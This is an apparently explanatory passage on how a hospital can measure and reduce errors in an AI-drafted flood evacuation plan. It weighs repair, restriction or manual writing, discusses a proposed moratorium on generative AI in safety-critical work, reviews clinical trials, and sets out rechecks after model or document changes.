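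Other comparisons suggest that people make similar mistakes. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians rated summaries of simulated patient records and found 11 inaccuracies in those written by AI and 12 in those written by clinicians. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports six omissions in 50 AI drafts. When six physicians wrote notes by hand for the same six cases, they left out the same item as the AI 58% of the time, so the missing details may have been unimportant.

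Human reviewers also miss errors in plans made by people. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* cites a study of peer review in which physicians missed 45% of simulated errors in treatment plans.

Nobody seems to know the usual error rate of evacuation plans written by hospital staff. The hospital can estimate its own by splitting its previous flood plan into statements and checking them in the same way as those in the new plan. If 4% of the old plan's statements are wrong, a new plan with 1% wrong is a clear improvement, unless its errors are more dangerous. The comparison may miss that staff have used the old plan in drills and may already know how to work around its mistakes.

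### Accept, repair, restrict or start again

The hospital can accept the plan if it meets every limit and the tests with seeded errors support the catch rates used in the estimate. The flood plan doesn't, so the hospital has to repair it, use the model only for the less dangerous parts, or write the plan without it.

Repair makes sense when the errors have a common cause that staff can fix, such as an outdated document or a bad search. A person should make the corrections, as after the reference-based check. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested having models correct themselves partway through simulated treatment of patients, using 150 cases where a model had made its first error. Models that were only told to reconsider fixed 24.8% of the errors, while models that were told the problem and the right action fixed 73.6%. But new and potentially unsafe elements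 appeared after 30.2% of the explanations, compared with 19.7% of the simple instructions to reconsider. Staff should therefore recheck the whole section after a repair.

Restricting what the model writes is the best choice for the flood plan as it stands. People can write the 30 critical statements from the site drawings, drug protocol and other sources, and two other people can check them. The model can still be used for the 100 minor statements. For the 70 major statements, a second, independent reviewer who caught 65% of the remaining errors would reduce the chance of any error from 22% to about 8%, which meets the limit. If each reviewer caught only 35% of the errors, the chance would still be 26%, and the hospital would have to write these statements itself too. Statements written by people need to meet the same limits, because a wrong dose is equally dangerous whether a person or the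 model wrote it.

The hospital should write the whole plan without a model if the reference set lacks most of the important facts or if no one has time for the review. *Evaluating and lowering AI hallucination cost*, a consultant's blog post, advises against using AI where errors are serious and validation takes a lot of work, unless either problem can be reduced. A flood plan has both problems, but restricting the model reduces the harm its errors can do.

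### Whether models belong in life-critical work

Some researchers would rule out all of these options except writing the plan by hand. In *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*, Cummings (2025) calls for a moratorium on generative AI in weapons until researchers can reliably predict hallucinations and developers have access to realistic test facilities. The paper extends the moratorium to any safety-critical system, which Cummings defines as one that can directly or indirectly cause injury or death. That definition would probably cover a model that drafts evacuation plans.

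Cummings argues that nobody can say when a model will hallucinate or how serious the error will be, and that human oversight can't make up for this. Operators who receive a lot of false information under time pressure become overloaded and start following the machine. In self-driving cars, AI systems have caused about twice as many crashes by detecting objects that aren't there as by missing real ones. Military drones went through 30 years of development before the armed forces deployed them, while generative AI had no comparable period of military testing.

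Some of the evidence is out of date. Cummings cites a result in which GPT-4 planned successfully in about 12% of attempts, and current models are far better. But a lower error rate doesn't remove the main objection, because even a model that rarely makes mistakes can make them unpredictably. Seeding errors has the same limitation, since it helps estimate how many errors remain undetected but not which statements are wrong.

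Wu and colleagues make the opposing argument, that harm from AI should be compared with the harm that happens without it. They tested models on 100 cases in which physicians had sought a specialist's advice. Depending on the model, the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, mostly by leaving something out. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37%. Doing nothing is a weak comparison for planning, where the alternative is usually a plan written by people. Their randomised study of 101 physicians is more relevant. Those with access to AI wrote better treatment plans than those who used conventional resources.

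A large trial in the Kenyan clinics only partly supports this. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without a model and enrolled 9,691 patients. Clinicians with the model wrote better treatment plans, and the median consultation took 11 minutes in both groups. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the model and 2.0% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant after adjustment. Reviewers attributed no serious harm to the model, but the trial was too small to rule out rare harms. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026), discussing the earlier Kenyan study, warns that good average performance can hide such harms.

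Cummings has the stronger case where people must act on the output within seconds or can't check it. A hospital preparing for a flood has days to compare each statement with its source, and can choose not to use the model for the most dangerous statements. A blanket moratorium would also prevent the hospital from using a model where testing shows it improves on the old plan. But the hospital has to do that testing, and until it has, the moratorium is safer for critical content.

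### Following the plan and rechecking after changes

After a plan is approved, staff should keep measuring errors by reporting every one they find during drills or real floods, including those that caused no harm, and recording which checks missed it. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians used AI to help create 7,545 notes and rated errors in 356 of them by type and possible harm. Rating a sample takes much less work than rating every note, but serious errors in the other notes can go unrecorded.

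A flood plan is used far less often than a clinical note, so successful drills are weak evidence that it works. Three drills without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to 63%. Drills are more useful for finding particular mistakes, especially if staff run them at night, with one lift out of service or with a key person absent.

The hospital also has to repeat some of the checks when something changes.

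| Change | What to recheck |
|---|---|
| A reference document | Every statement that relies on it, and everything that depends on those statements |
| The drafting model, its settings or the prompt | New drafts, with a new set of seeded errors and a recalibrated abstention threshold |
| The checker or search index | Catch and false alarm rates, and any approved critical statements that relied on the old version |
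| The building, equipment or staff | The affected parts of the plan, by going to look as well as by reading |

A new model makes the old catch rates unreliable for the next draft, although it doesn't change the text of a plan the hospital has already approved. Agweyu and colleagues note that companies often update their models and that performance can drift, and they recommend continuous monitoring like that used for new medicines. If a provider changes a model without notice, the hospital may first notice the change in the results of its fixed test prompts, so it should run them before each new draft, even when the model's name is the same.
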